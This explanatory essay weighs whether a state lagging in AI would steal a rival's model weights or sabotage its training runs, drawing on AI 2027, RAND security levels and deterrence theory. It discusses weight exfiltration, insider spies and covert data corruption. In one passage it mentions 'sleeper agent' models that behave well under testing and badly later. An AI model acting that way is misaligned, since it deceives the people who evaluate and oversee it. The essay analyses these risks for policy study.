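# Stealing a rival's AI model weights or sabotaging its training: how a lagging state might choose

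## What weights and training runs are, and how a rival can copy or disrupt them

States compete over advanced artificial intelligence mostly in the open, by buying chips, recruiting researchers and training better models. A state that falls behind can also steal the leader's best model or sabotage the leader's effort to build the next one. Writers on AI and security disagree about which a lagging state would choose. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 about a race between the United States and China, the lagging state steals the leader's model. Theorists of "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), who think rival states will deter one another with threats of sabotage, expect a lagging state to choose sabotage.

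The choice between theft and sabotage is most pressing for a state that is only months behind a rival whose AI has started to speed up AI research. China in 2026 is not far from that position. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, its best models do about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, while the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. Which option such a state should choose depends first on what it could copy or disrupt.

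### The weights file

A modern AI model is a very long calculation. The program converts text into numbers, combines them with other numbers called weights in layer after layer, and predicts what should follow. The weights store what the model learns, but they start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. During a training run, the developer feeds in enormous quantities of text, measures how wrong each prediction is, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Thousands of chips repeat this for weeks or months, and further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions or work through problems.

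The weights file of a frontier model, one that matches the most capable in existence, takes up terabytes. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, assumes 4 terabytes at the end of 2025 and 8 at the end of 2026. He also assumes one byte per weight, which implies several trillion weights. That is a lot of data to move out of a guarded building unnoticed, but a few ordinary hard drives could hold it.

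*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why so much of a model's value lies in its weights file. Reproducing the weights takes the chips, data and techniques used to train them, but someone with a copy needs only enough chips to run the model and the architecture (the layout of the calculation), which a thief may be able to infer from the weights. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). These prices are old, but they give a sense of how much a thief could save.

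A thief who copies the file still lacks the leader's chips, training code, data, records of failed experiments, and the judgement of the people who ran those experiments. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short essay that he says was hasty, Banerjee thinks a thief would learn the architecture but not much else about how the developer does its research. However, if the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, he thinks a thief might get trade secrets by asking the model for them.

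A thief can use the stolen model, adapt it and strip out its safeguards, but cannot straightforwardly build its successor, so it matters which model is stolen. A foreign state can often pay to use a public model, or train its own on the public model's answers (distillation). It has no such access to a model that the developer keeps for internal work. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, treats these unreleased systems as the most worth stealing, particularly those that help to automate AI research.

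### Algorithmic secrets

A thief can also go after the recipe. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, use "algorithmic insights" for the new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper: a more efficient architecture, say, or a better way to clean training data. Others call them algorithmic secrets. They are tiny by comparison with weights. Dean's benchmark for a successful theft of weights is a couple of terabytes a month; for secrets it is one kilobyte a month, about the length of a paragraph, so long as it comes from the ten most useful kilobytes that the developer produced in that time. (He calls this a millionfold difference. On his own figures it is about two billion.)

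Secrets are also harder to protect than weights. A developer can keep its weights on a few well-guarded servers, but its know-how is in code, chat messages, slides and people's heads. Dean estimates that around 1,000 staff at a leading company have fairly broad access to it. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about human sources, including employees who simply talk too much. Some pointed out that an overheard phone call could reveal an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

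Stolen weights give the thief a working system at once, whereas a stolen algorithmic secret is useful only once somebody with chips, data and good engineers applies it, though it then improves every later model as well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that turned raw language models into usable assistants. A state that had obtained it before publication would have had no model to deploy, but would have made each of its own models much more useful from then on. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold reduction each year. On that trend, obtaining a year of a rival's secrets would help a state about as much as tripling its chips.

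One operation may well capture both the weights and the secrets. Banerjee suspects that an attacker skilled enough to reach the weights has probably already taken many of the secrets.

### The range of sabotage

Sabotage ranges from hidden software faults to missile strikes. In the most covert attacks, an attacker corrupts training data or plants subtle errors in the training software, so that the run produces a poor model and the engineers blame themselves. The Cipher Brief describes a variant in which the attacker makes the model behave well under testing and badly later; researchers have built such "sleeper agents" in the laboratory. More conspicuous attacks include cyberattacks that shut down a data centre or its power and cooling, and the most conspicuous are physical attacks on buildings, chips or supply lines. A more conspicuous attack does not always do more damage. Developers save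 copies of the weights during a run, so a sudden outage may set them back little more than the time it takes to restart, whereas a fault that nobody notices for two months can ruin two months of work. Dean expects both sides in his scenario to begin covertly for this reason, since a lasting bug can hold a rival back for weeks or months, and to care less about concealment once relations have broken down.

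### RAND's security levels

How hard it is to steal weights depends on the attacker. RAND's 2024 report sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into a single operation, and defined a security level for each. A developer at a given level can probably stop attackers of the corresponding class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Team and time | Budget, up to |
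|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

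The budgets understate the gap between the lower and upper rows, because state agencies also have infrastructure and access built up over decades. Insiders are in the third class despite having little money because they already have access to the building. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 operations of the fourth class a year, but only a handful of the fifth. It describes SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most operations of the fifth class. A state that thought its future depended on a rival's model would presumably use one of those few operations to steal it, so SL5 is the level that matters here.

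The leading developers are some way short of it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter essay, puts them at "broadly equivalent" to SL3, meaning they might stop a criminal gang but should not expect to stop a state. It credits Anthropic with some measures closer to SL4, such as limits on how fast data can leave its network, but also lists recent lapses at the company. In April 2026, unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, through access it had given to a contractor. Using a model is very different from having its weights, but the episode gives little reason to think Anthropic could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

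The SL3 rating is one writer's judgement, not an audit, and it could be too high. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) lists 262 controls for reaching that level and allows six to twelve months to put them in place.

Estimates of how soon anyone could reach SL5 vary. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a task force of about 40 people that hoped to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years. Dean thinks a top-priority government effort could get from SL3 to SL5 in about twelve months. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that SL5 facilities for running finished models are possible now, with proven technology. These facilities would have few outside connections and fixed software. That may suit a defence ministry but not a laboratory whose researchers change their code every day, and the models those researchers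 are working on are the ones a rival most wants.

At an AI security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. People who attend such workshops are probably more worried than most, which makes their agreement weaker evidence of the risk.

None of this measures protection against sabotage. RAND's 2024 report excluded attacks that corrupt or disable a model. A developer could guard its weights perfectly and still lose a training run to an attack on the local power grid.

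### The research multiplier

A six-month lead matters more if it can grow, and it may grow because AI has begun to do AI research. The research multiplier measures how much AI speeds up that research. With a multiplier of 2, researchers and their AI systems do in one month what would take the researchers two months alone. A better model raises the multiplier, which brings the next model sooner, which raises the multiplier again.

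In Dean's scenario, the leading American company has a research-speed multiplier of 2 in December 2026 and its Chinese rival has 1.5. If those multipliers held for six months, the American company would complete twelve months' worth of research at the old human pace and the Chinese company nine, so a lead of six months' worth of research would grow to nine. In the scenario, the multipliers instead rise to 25 and 10 in August 2027, and to 1,000 and 200 in December 2027. These figures are a forecaster's assumptions, and nobody has measured anything comparable.

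The leader's research advantage can grow even if its lead in time stays the same. A rival who is always six months behind is missing about eight months' worth of research when the leader's multiplier is 1.3, and more than twelve years' worth when it is 25. This is why an unreleased research model would be so valuable to steal. In Banerjee's hypothetical example, a lagging state that copied and used a model with a multiplier of 5 could speed up its own research fivefold and perhaps overtake the leader.

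There are reasons to doubt that the lead will compound. Research needs experiments and experiments need chips, so an AI that has ideas ten times faster will still spend much of its time waiting for chips. A follower also learns from whatever the leader publishes or lets slip. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, accept that there is good evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but find it much less clear how far this will accelerate AI capabilities. The gap between the two countries has not obviously widened yet either. The Cipher Brief reported expert estimates of seven to ten months in 2025, and 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months for 2026. These figures probably rest on different methods, so they do not show that China is catching up, but they give no sign of a runaway lead either. Still, a lagging government might act without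 being certain that the lead will compound, if it thinks this likely enough to make waiting look dangerous.

### What copying and wrecking each change

Theft raises the thief's level and leaves the victim's model intact. Sabotage lowers the victim's pace and gives the attacker nothing directly.

The same two states are six months of research apart, with multipliers of 2 and 1.5. If the follower steals the leader's best model, the gap between their best models disappears that day, but the leader's research continues at the same pace. The follower might also reach a multiplier of 2 and keep level if it has as many chips and equally good researchers; otherwise it starts to fall behind again, though from a much better position.

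If the follower instead uses sabotage to cut the leader's pace by a third for six months, the leader completes eight months' worth of research in that time and the follower nine. The gap shrinks from six months to five, when it would otherwise have grown to nine. But the follower's own model is no better than it would have been without the sabotage, and the gap starts to widen again once the leader repairs the damage, unless the follower keeps sabotaging it successfully.

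Sabotage may require hitting more targets than theft, too. The United States has several developers at or near the front, and a thief needs to get into only one of them. If a saboteur cripples one company, another may take its place within weeks. Sabotage also helps every other competitor of the victim as much as it helps the state that took the risk.

On the other hand, theft does not help a state that mainly fears what the leader will build next. A copy of this year's model does not stop the leader from training a far more powerful one. Of the two options, only sabotage can delay that.

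Theft and sabotage can overlap. The Cipher Brief notes that a stolen model with strong hacking skills would improve the thief's cyber operations, which might include sabotage. Both also tend to start with secret access to the rival's systems or staff. But using the same access for both is hard to sustain, because engineers will investigate a training run that keeps failing, and they may find the intruder who was waiting to copy the next model.

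## Why AI 2027 and similar scenarios have the lagging state steal

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a lagging state choosing theft. It is a forecast written as a story that moves forward a few months at a time, and it predicts events without recommending them. Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and his colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can), although their median estimates were somewhat later. They warned that the forecast becomes much less certain after 2026, once AI starts to speed up AI research, and the theft falls in that less certain period.

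### One chance to steal

AI 2027 follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In the middle of 2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, which is close to 80,000 Hours' estimate of the real gap in 2026. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, a mix of smuggled chips, older chips it can still buy, and domestic chips about three years behind the best. Its leader, who has long preferred factories to software companies, decides that he can no longer ignore AI. The government starts to nationalise AI research, pools the best researchers around DeepCent, and builds an enormous data centre in a secure zone beside a nuclear power station. Some officials discuss blockading or invading Taiwan to undercut the West's advantage in chips directly.

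China is behind on algorithms as well as chips. OpenBrain finds better algorithms faster than DeepCent because it uses its own models for research, and DeepCent's models are weaker. Chinese spies already steal OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets all the time. China's intelligence agencies now plan to steal the weights too, which is much more complex. They think they can do it, "but perhaps only once", because OpenBrain will detect the theft and tighten its security. They can either steal OpenBrain's current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one that they may no longer be able to reach.

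A rough calculation favors waiting to steal Agent-2 over stealing Agent-1. At the end of 2026, the latest version of Agent-1 doubles OpenBrain's research speed, and Agent-2 will triple it. If a stolen model worked as well in China as it does at OpenBrain, Agent-1 would raise DeepCent's research speed multiplier from 1.5 to 2, and Agent-2 would raise it to 3. The gain from Agent-2 would be three times as large, so waiting would be better unless the chance of success fell by more than two-thirds. This leaves out the months DeepCent could have spent using Agent-1, and the chip shortage that would keep it from getting the full benefit of either model. Even so, a state with one attempt has good reason to wait for a better model unless it expects the developer's security to improve very quickly.

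In the scenario, security improves quickly, and China's access shrinks with it. Dean estimates that about 2,000 OpenBrain employees have broad access to its latest research secrets at the end of 2026, and that 20 of them are passing information to China, as spies or under pressure. (He started from a rate of 0.5%, roughly the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project.) By April 2027 OpenBrain has cut access to 300 people, three of whom work for China. China has one source left in August and none in December. American intelligence has only three sources inside DeepCent at the end of 2026 and none by the following August.

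These numbers are guesses, but they point to two reasons for theft. China's advantage over the United States is in people on the inside, which a theft needs. This advantage will not last, so a government that waits for a better occasion to use its spies may lose their access before it comes.

### The theft of Agent-2 and the American reply

In January 2027 OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2 and uses it for internal research. Officially, only the team that works on it, the company's leaders and security staff, and a few dozen American officials know what it can do, but the Chinese spies also know. In February the company demonstrates the model to the government, where officials are most interested in its hacking. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. The president puts off a decision on nationalising the company and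 settles for stricter security terms in its defence contract.

In AI 2027, China's leaders order the theft of OpenBrain's model weights, and their agencies carry it out in less than two hours with help from inside the company. An AI system that monitors OpenBrain's network notices the unusual traffic that morning, and the company tells the White House. The signs of a state operation are obvious. This discovery is faster than the security specialists whom Dean polled would expect. They gave slightly less than even odds that the government would learn of such a theft within a month.

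In *AI 2027*, Russia tries to steal Agent-2 at the same time and fails, because it started late and had not put people in the right places. Its spies regularly take algorithmic secrets from American companies, but Russia has no notable AI project that could use them. Theft is therefore an option in the scenario only for a lagging state that has prepared for years and has the chips and researchers to use what it steals.

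The American government's first priority is to prevent another theft, and it adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. The president also authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. So it is the leading state that commits the first act of sabotage in the story, and it does so in retaliation. (Dean assumes some minor attempts to corrupt training data in 2026, too small to affect the plot.)

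The American cyberattacks do no serious immediate damage. By then China has 40% of its AI computing power in the secure zone, where it has closed connections to outside networks and restricted what each team can see. It began this work in mid-2026, well before the theft, because it expected the Americans to use cyberattacks to win the race anyway. If a lagging state expects attacks whatever it does, and has already built its defenses, the threat of retaliation does little to deter it from stealing. The United States might have found a more painful response than hacking. In the scenario, both countries also move forces around Taiwan to show they are serious.

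### Two months behind

By August 2027, DeepCent has tested Agent-2, put it to work and trained it further, and is two months behind instead of six. Meanwhile, OpenBrain has built Agent-3 and is working on Agent-4. OpenBrain's research multiplier is 25, and China's is 10. AI 2027 attributes the slower Chinese pace mainly to computing power, which limits what DeepCent can do with the stolen model. China has 10% of the world's total, while American companies have 70%, including OpenBrain's 20%. This seven-to-one American advantage is smaller than the sixteen-to-one advantage that 80,000 Hours reports for 2026.

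China's lag gets shorter in calendar months, but the amount of research it represents grows. In 2026, when OpenBrain's research multiplier is about 1.5, China is behind by about nine months of research at the pace without AI help. By August 2027, after two months in which the multiplier rises from 10 to 25, it is behind by about three years of research at that pace. The theft keeps China in the race but doesn't stop this gap from growing.

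China's leaders can see this, and they have few ways left to respond. New American export controls will probably widen the gap. The Americans have caught the last Chinese spy at OpenBrain, but China had already learned the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. China has approached American diplomats about arms control without success. The doves in Beijing suggest trying harder to steal the weights again, perhaps by getting people inside a data centre. The hawks want action against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC still produces more than 80% of American AI chips.

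Theft is the moderate option in this debate. The hawks' proposal is a form of sabotage, since losing TSMC would slow every American developer at once. So even in *AI 2027*, the lagging state starts to consider sabotage once theft has become difficult and no longer gains it enough. The leader is making similar plans in the scenario, where the White House has asked the Pentagon to prepare options for physical attacks on Chinese data centres as a last resort.

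In AI 2027, China seems to have no option between another theft and a possible war over Taiwan. A covert sabotage campaign that delayed OpenBrain by months would be an obvious one, and Dean's forecast explains why the scenario leaves it out.

### Why China's sabotage achieves so little

Dean expects both countries to prioritize sabotage in 2027, and he estimates how much each slows the other. He ties the estimates to a measure of hacking ability he calls the hacking horizon. This is the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate at no greater cost than a top team of five human hackers, where length is the time the team takes.

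| | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI's hacking horizon | 5 hours | 24 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |
| Chinese AI's hacking horizon | 2 hours | 10 hours | 100 hours | 4,000 hours |
| Slowdown the US inflicts on China | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| Slowdown China inflicts on the US | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |

The percentages are cuts in the other side's research multiplier. China's multiplier in December 2027 is 200, and without American sabotage it would have been about 333. The American multiplier is 1,000, and without Chinese sabotage it would have been about 1,053. (A footnote in the forecast gives an example for August 2027 in which China holds the American multiplier down to 25 from 27.78. That is a cut of 10%, the figure for American sabotage of China. The 3% in the table would mean a cut from about 25.8.)

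In this forecast, sabotage is a poor choice for whoever is behind in AI. Dean assumes that hacking ability rises with research ability, so the state with the better research models also has the better hackers. The leader can therefore slow its rival down, and the rival can do little in return. At the time of the theft, neither side would gain much from sabotage. A 2% slowdown lasting a year would set OpenBrain back about a week. DeepCent's multiplier rises from 1.5 in December 2026 to 4 in April 2027, presumably in large part because of the stolen model. On these numbers, a lagging state would be foolish to risk its access to OpenBrain by attempting sabotage.

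Weak hacking ability is less of an obstacle to theft than to sabotage. A theft has to succeed only once, at a time when Chinese AI is behind by a factor of about two and a half and human spies can make up some of the difference. Sabotage has to keep working month after month against AI systems that look for the damage and repair it, and by the end of 2027 Chinese AI is behind by a factor of 50.

The 40% figure rests partly on a poll Dean ran in January 2025 with a group of ten at an online security forecasting session, which had a response rate of 90%. Dean asked them to suppose that the United States and China were sabotaging each other's AI development, and to estimate how far ahead American AI would have to be at hacking for the United States to gain at least an extra month of lead within three months. Their answer was a hacking horizon about 23 times as long as China's. Dean loosely interprets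 this to mean that an advantage of 10 to 50 times would produce a slowdown of about a third. OpenBrain reaches the top of that range in December 2027.

Nine or ten guesses about a kind of conflict that has never happened are weak evidence. The question also covered only American sabotage of China, so the 5% for Chinese sabotage of America is Dean's own judgement. Still, if a state needs AI that is 23 times better at hacking to gain one month, a state whose AI is worse than its rival's should not expect to gain much from cyberattacks.

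This reasoning applies to cyberattacks, but much less to other kinds of sabotage. An insider who damages a training run does not need better AI than the victim's, and neither does a navy that blockades Taiwan. If China has 20 people inside OpenBrain at the end of 2026, it could use some of them to do damage instead of copying files. OpenBrain is also in some ways the easier target, because it spreads its work across more sites than DeepCent and is slower to secure them. Using RAND's scale with decimals added, Dean rates weight security in April 2027 at 3.8 for OpenBrain and 4.2 for DeepCent. He thinks China's weakness in attack outweighs America's weakness in defence. That may be right, but the scenario assumes it without testing it.

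### Whether China could steal again

The authors were less sure of all this than the story suggests. One of them has since written that it was a toss-up whether China would also steal Agent-3 or Agent-4. They settled on a single theft partly because OpenBrain and the American government could quickly and cheaply make the next one much harder and slower. They also thought that China, only two or three months behind through 2027, had too little to gain from a newer model to justify the extra effort. This second reason is hard to reconcile with a multiplier of 25, at which even two months is a great deal of research. On the other hand, a theft that took months to prepare and complete might deliver a model that was already out of date.

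The same author said that they had thought less about sabotage and had assumed, without much confidence, that the two sides' efforts would roughly cancel out. He thought the story could change considerably if attack turned out to be easier than defence, with sabotage slowing both countries down, as in MAIM. Dean's table fits the original assumption fairly well until the summer of 2027, when neither side is losing much, but not by December, when China loses 40% and the United States 5%.

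Some readers thought AI 2027 made repeat theft too difficult. The main obstacle in the scenario is the size of the file. Agent-3 takes up about ten terabytes, and OpenBrain closes many of the fast connections out of its data centres, so copying the model by the same method as the first theft would take more than three months. American intelligence is confident that it would notice preparations for anything more ambitious. But one reader who had commented on a draft pointed to a trend towards smaller models that get more of their ability from the later rounds of training, and thought distillation might shrink them further than the scenario assumed. He guessed that China would have stolen a second time.

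Dean's own figures partly support this objection. He expects the leading model to shrink from ten terabytes in April 2027 to five in December. If OpenBrain's restrictions meant that stealing ten terabytes took three months, stealing five would take only six weeks. Another reader thought China could learn a lot just by distilling the models OpenBrain sells. In the scenario, OpenBrain starts selling a cheaper version of Agent-3 in July 2027, which China could have distilled.

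The dispute is over only one or two more thefts, because OpenBrain builds just three main models before the end of 2027, when Dean expects it to reach SL5, and an operation that takes months can happen only a few times before then. It still affects when the first theft should happen. A state that can steal repeatedly has no reason to wait for Agent-2, so it should take Agent-1 as soon as it can and steal again later. In either case, easier theft makes sabotage less attractive to the lagging state, because it has more to lose if an investigation exposes its spies.

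### How often other scenarios turn to theft

Many forecasts give a lagging state a strong motive to act without settling what it would do. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), which has reportedly been influential in American policy circles, predicts that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the free world's survival will depend on the race (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum 2025). A government in Beijing that thought the same way would accept large risks to avoid losing, but it would not necessarily steal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* points out that a state committed to the race has reason both to speed up its own AI and to slow down its competitors', so both theft and sabotage remain options.

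People who play these governments in simulations often steal. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams act as states and AI companies racing to build radically transformative AI. The sessions ran from September 2020 to July 2024 and totaled almost 200 hours. Theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common actions the facilitators saw. Cyber operations were widespread, especially for spying.

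But the games do not show theft replacing sabotage. The facilitators also report that races often split the players into national blocs, and that the losing bloc then used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Players sometimes used force earlier too, mostly over Taiwan. This resembles the sequence in *AI 2027*, where China steals while the race is open and considers force when it seems to be losing. The evidence comes from what three facilitators recalled when a specialist questioned them, and it does not separate weights from secrets, although secrets are far easier to steal. It does suggest that a study of which option a lagging state chooses should ask at what stage of the race the state is choosing.

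*A 2032 Takeoff Story*, which Dean published as romeo (2025), describes a slower future that splits into two branches in 2033. Dean wrote it over three Sundays and no longer stands by every detail. In the branch where AI improves faster, China is behind. Its spies obtain the exact algorithms and code behind the best American model, but China still cannot easily reproduce the model, which took more than six months to train on enormous amounts of user data. China considers stealing the weights, but cannot do so quickly until the companies start running the model in less secure data centres around the world. American AI becomes superintelligent within months.

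In the other branch, the United States falls behind. China builds robots and chip factories so quickly that it overtakes the Americans in computing power. Both countries have been sabotaging each other for some time, whenever they were confident they could keep it secret. Once the American government thinks it is losing, it worries less about detection and attacks the Chinese AI companies harder. After a few months, China discovers many of these operations. It blockades Taiwan, which cuts the supply of new AI chips to the United States by 40%, and retaliates through its spies in American companies. The sabotage slows both countries, but China keeps its lead and wins the war that follows.

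This is the only one of these stories in which the lagging state, here the United States, relies on sabotage. romeo does not explain why it sabotages instead of stealing, but the reason may be that China's lead is in factories, and copying a model does much less to close that kind of lead than one that comes from having a better model. Chinese spies, who only steal in *AI 2027*, also help carry out sabotage in this branch in 2034. They are good at it because they have got further into American companies than American spies have into Chinese ones.

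*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* borrows OpenBrain from *AI 2027* but has China go to war. China cannot keep up with even a slow-growing OpenBrain using its older and smuggled chips, so it invades Taiwan in late 2026 to gain computing power. The invasion mostly succeeds, but TSMC's engineers destroy their factory to keep it from the invaders, so the outcome is closer to sabotage of everyone who depended on the factory.

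| Storyline | Lagging state | Its main move |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | China | Steals the weights of Agent-2 |
| romeo, faster branch | China | Takes algorithms through spies and considers stealing weights |
| romeo, slower branch | United States | Sabotages Chinese AI companies |
| *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* | China | Invades Taiwan |

That makes one theft of weights, one theft of secrets, one campaign of sabotage and one invasion. These four cases don't show that scenarios usually have the lagging state steal weights. Theft of some kind occurs in two of the four, and in two of the three in which China is behind. The sample is also less varied than it looks, because Dean worked on two of the three works and the third borrows from the first. Intelligence Rising is better evidence that theft is common, because many different people played it.

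### Whether theft just makes a better story

Theft is easier to tell as a story than covert sabotage. It happens on a particular day, somebody is plainly responsible, and it turns a race that China was losing into a close one. With sabotage, a training run goes badly, and for weeks nobody knows whether to blame a saboteur or a bug. *AI 2027*'s five authors certainly cared about how it would read, since one of them, the blogger Scott Alexander, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

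There is less sign that AI 2027 includes the theft for drama. The scenario was written one period at a time, reportedly without aiming for any particular ending. It leaves out a second theft, which would have been at least as exciting as the first, because China would probably not have found it worthwhile. Players of the game Intelligence Rising also chose to steal, though they had no readers to please. They too may have preferred moves with a visible result.

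Convenience better explains why AI 2027 contains so little sabotage. The scenario assumes that the two sides' efforts cancel out, which avoids having to work out how each attack would change every later date, but its own forecast stops supporting that assumption before the end of 2027. If sabotage had slowed both countries by a third from February onwards, Agent-3 and Agent-4 would have arrived later, and China would have had more time to use the model it had stolen.

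## Why deterrence theorists expect the lagging state to sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data. They expect that when one state gets close to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, its rivals will sabotage the project or threaten to. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first because the other could still destroy it.

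They also recommend this standoff as the safest way through a dangerous period. Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the prediction and the recommendation are hard to tell apart. Only the prediction is relevant to what a lagging state would choose.

### A threat to survival, and an easy target

Deterrence theorists expect sabotage because they think a rival's superintelligence would threaten the lagging state's survival. A rival that controls its superintelligence may develop weapons that defeat every other country's defences, perhaps including their nuclear forces. If the rival loses control of it, every country is in danger, including the rival. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, add that promises would not help, since Russia would hardly be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence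 peacefully. They worry less about any one superweapon than about how fast a state with superhuman engineers could produce new ones.

Theft addresses only one of these fears. Stealing the rival's model might protect a state from domination by giving it the same superhuman engineers. It would not help if the rival's AI escaped control, and running a second copy might increase the danger. So a government that mainly fears an accident has reason to sabotage the rival's training even when it could steal the model.

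The danger becomes acute when AI takes over AI research completely. Hendrycks and Khoja call this an intelligence recursion, as distinct from research in which AI only assists people. The factor by which AI speeds up research would then climb so fast that a state a few months behind could soon have no way to catch up.

AI projects are also much easier to disrupt than to defend, at least for now. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but that would take time and money away from its effort to stay ahead.

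The theory arranges the lagging state's options as a ladder that starts with espionage. Intelligence agencies find out what a project is doing, where it runs and who works on it, so they know what to target. The next step is sabotage, which ranges from covert interference to physical attacks on data centres, and the last is attacks on targets unrelated to AI. A state climbs only as far as it must, and the rival has a chance to back down at each step. A state doesn't need strong beliefs about superintelligence to take the lower steps because, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it.

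Deterrence theorists expect a lagging state to start by getting spies into the rival's companies, as it does in *AI 2027*. In their account, the spies help choose targets for sabotage instead of copying weights.

Deterrence ideally works through the threat alone, so the prediction is hard to test. Ten years without a major attack on an AI project could mean that the threat worked or that states never thought of making it. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt frontier AI development, David Abecassis asks why states have not already made such threats or gone beyond export controls to stop a rival's AI. One possible answer is that no government yet believes a rival is close enough to warrant such steps.

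### Delaney's three premises

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review from December 2025, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, tries to estimate how likely the theory is to be right. He assumes that the United States is ahead and China behind, and breaks the argument into three premises, each conditional on the ones before it.

| Premise | Credence |
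|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | About 70% |
| China will then attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months | About 60% |
| The United States will then back down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying these gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that such dynamics slow AI by six months or more. But his premise about Chinese attacks already includes the six-month delay. By his definitions, then, the chance that China expects disaster and carries out sabotage that causes this delay is 70% of 60%, or 42%, and 25% is the chance that the United States also gives in. The 42% figure is better for studying what the lagging state does. It still leaves out sabotage that delays the Americans by less than six months, so on Delaney's figures China is more likely than not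 to attempt something, unless small-scale sabotage is much rarer than he seems to think.

One analyst considers whether China will expect to lose its power. He thinks an acceleration in AI lasting months or years would give Chinese intelligence time to notice, and that China will see the danger more clearly as AI improves. But he notes that more influential figures in China than in America doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, the danger could take China by surprise. He adds that even superintelligence might fail to disarm a nuclear power, and that China would still be hard to coerce if a few dozen of its warheads survived.

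Evidence about Chinese thinking gives some reason to go below 70%, at least for the present. Mazarr, a deterrence specialist at RAND, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, according to most reports, Chinese officials see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use counts as much as having the best model. He thinks the officials are roughly right. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that nobody faces a single moment of defeat. But a government could change its mind quickly if one country's research visibly began to advance much faster.

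China might attack to protect its sovereignty. States take great risks to keep theirs, and the United States has sometimes overthrown governments that it thought threatened its core interests. Delaney doubts that any promise the United States made beforehand would bind it once it was dominant. But he also thinks a Chinese government would find it hard, psychologically and institutionally, to launch an attack. Cyberattacks between great powers are already routine, but missile strikes on another country's civilian data centres are far outside the norm. Launching an attack would be easier if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

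Delaney thinks the Americans might yield because the public cares little about AI dominance and would care a great deal about avoiding nuclear war, so a mutual slowdown could look attractive. But he thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own. He therefore expects a China frightened enough to attack to accept limits on itself as well. On this view, sabotage is a way to make both sides slow down, and theft better suits a state that wants to win the race, or at least stay in it, because using sabotage for that purpose would undermine the bargain.

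### When theft removes the reason to sabotage

The two schools come closest to agreeing on what happens if a lagging state can keep stealing. Delaney observes that if the lagging state can still copy poorly guarded weights well into the period when AI is speeding up AI research, its rival may never gain a large lead for it to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney had likewise argued earlier that China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to, and might stay competitive that way even if its own industry could not keep up.

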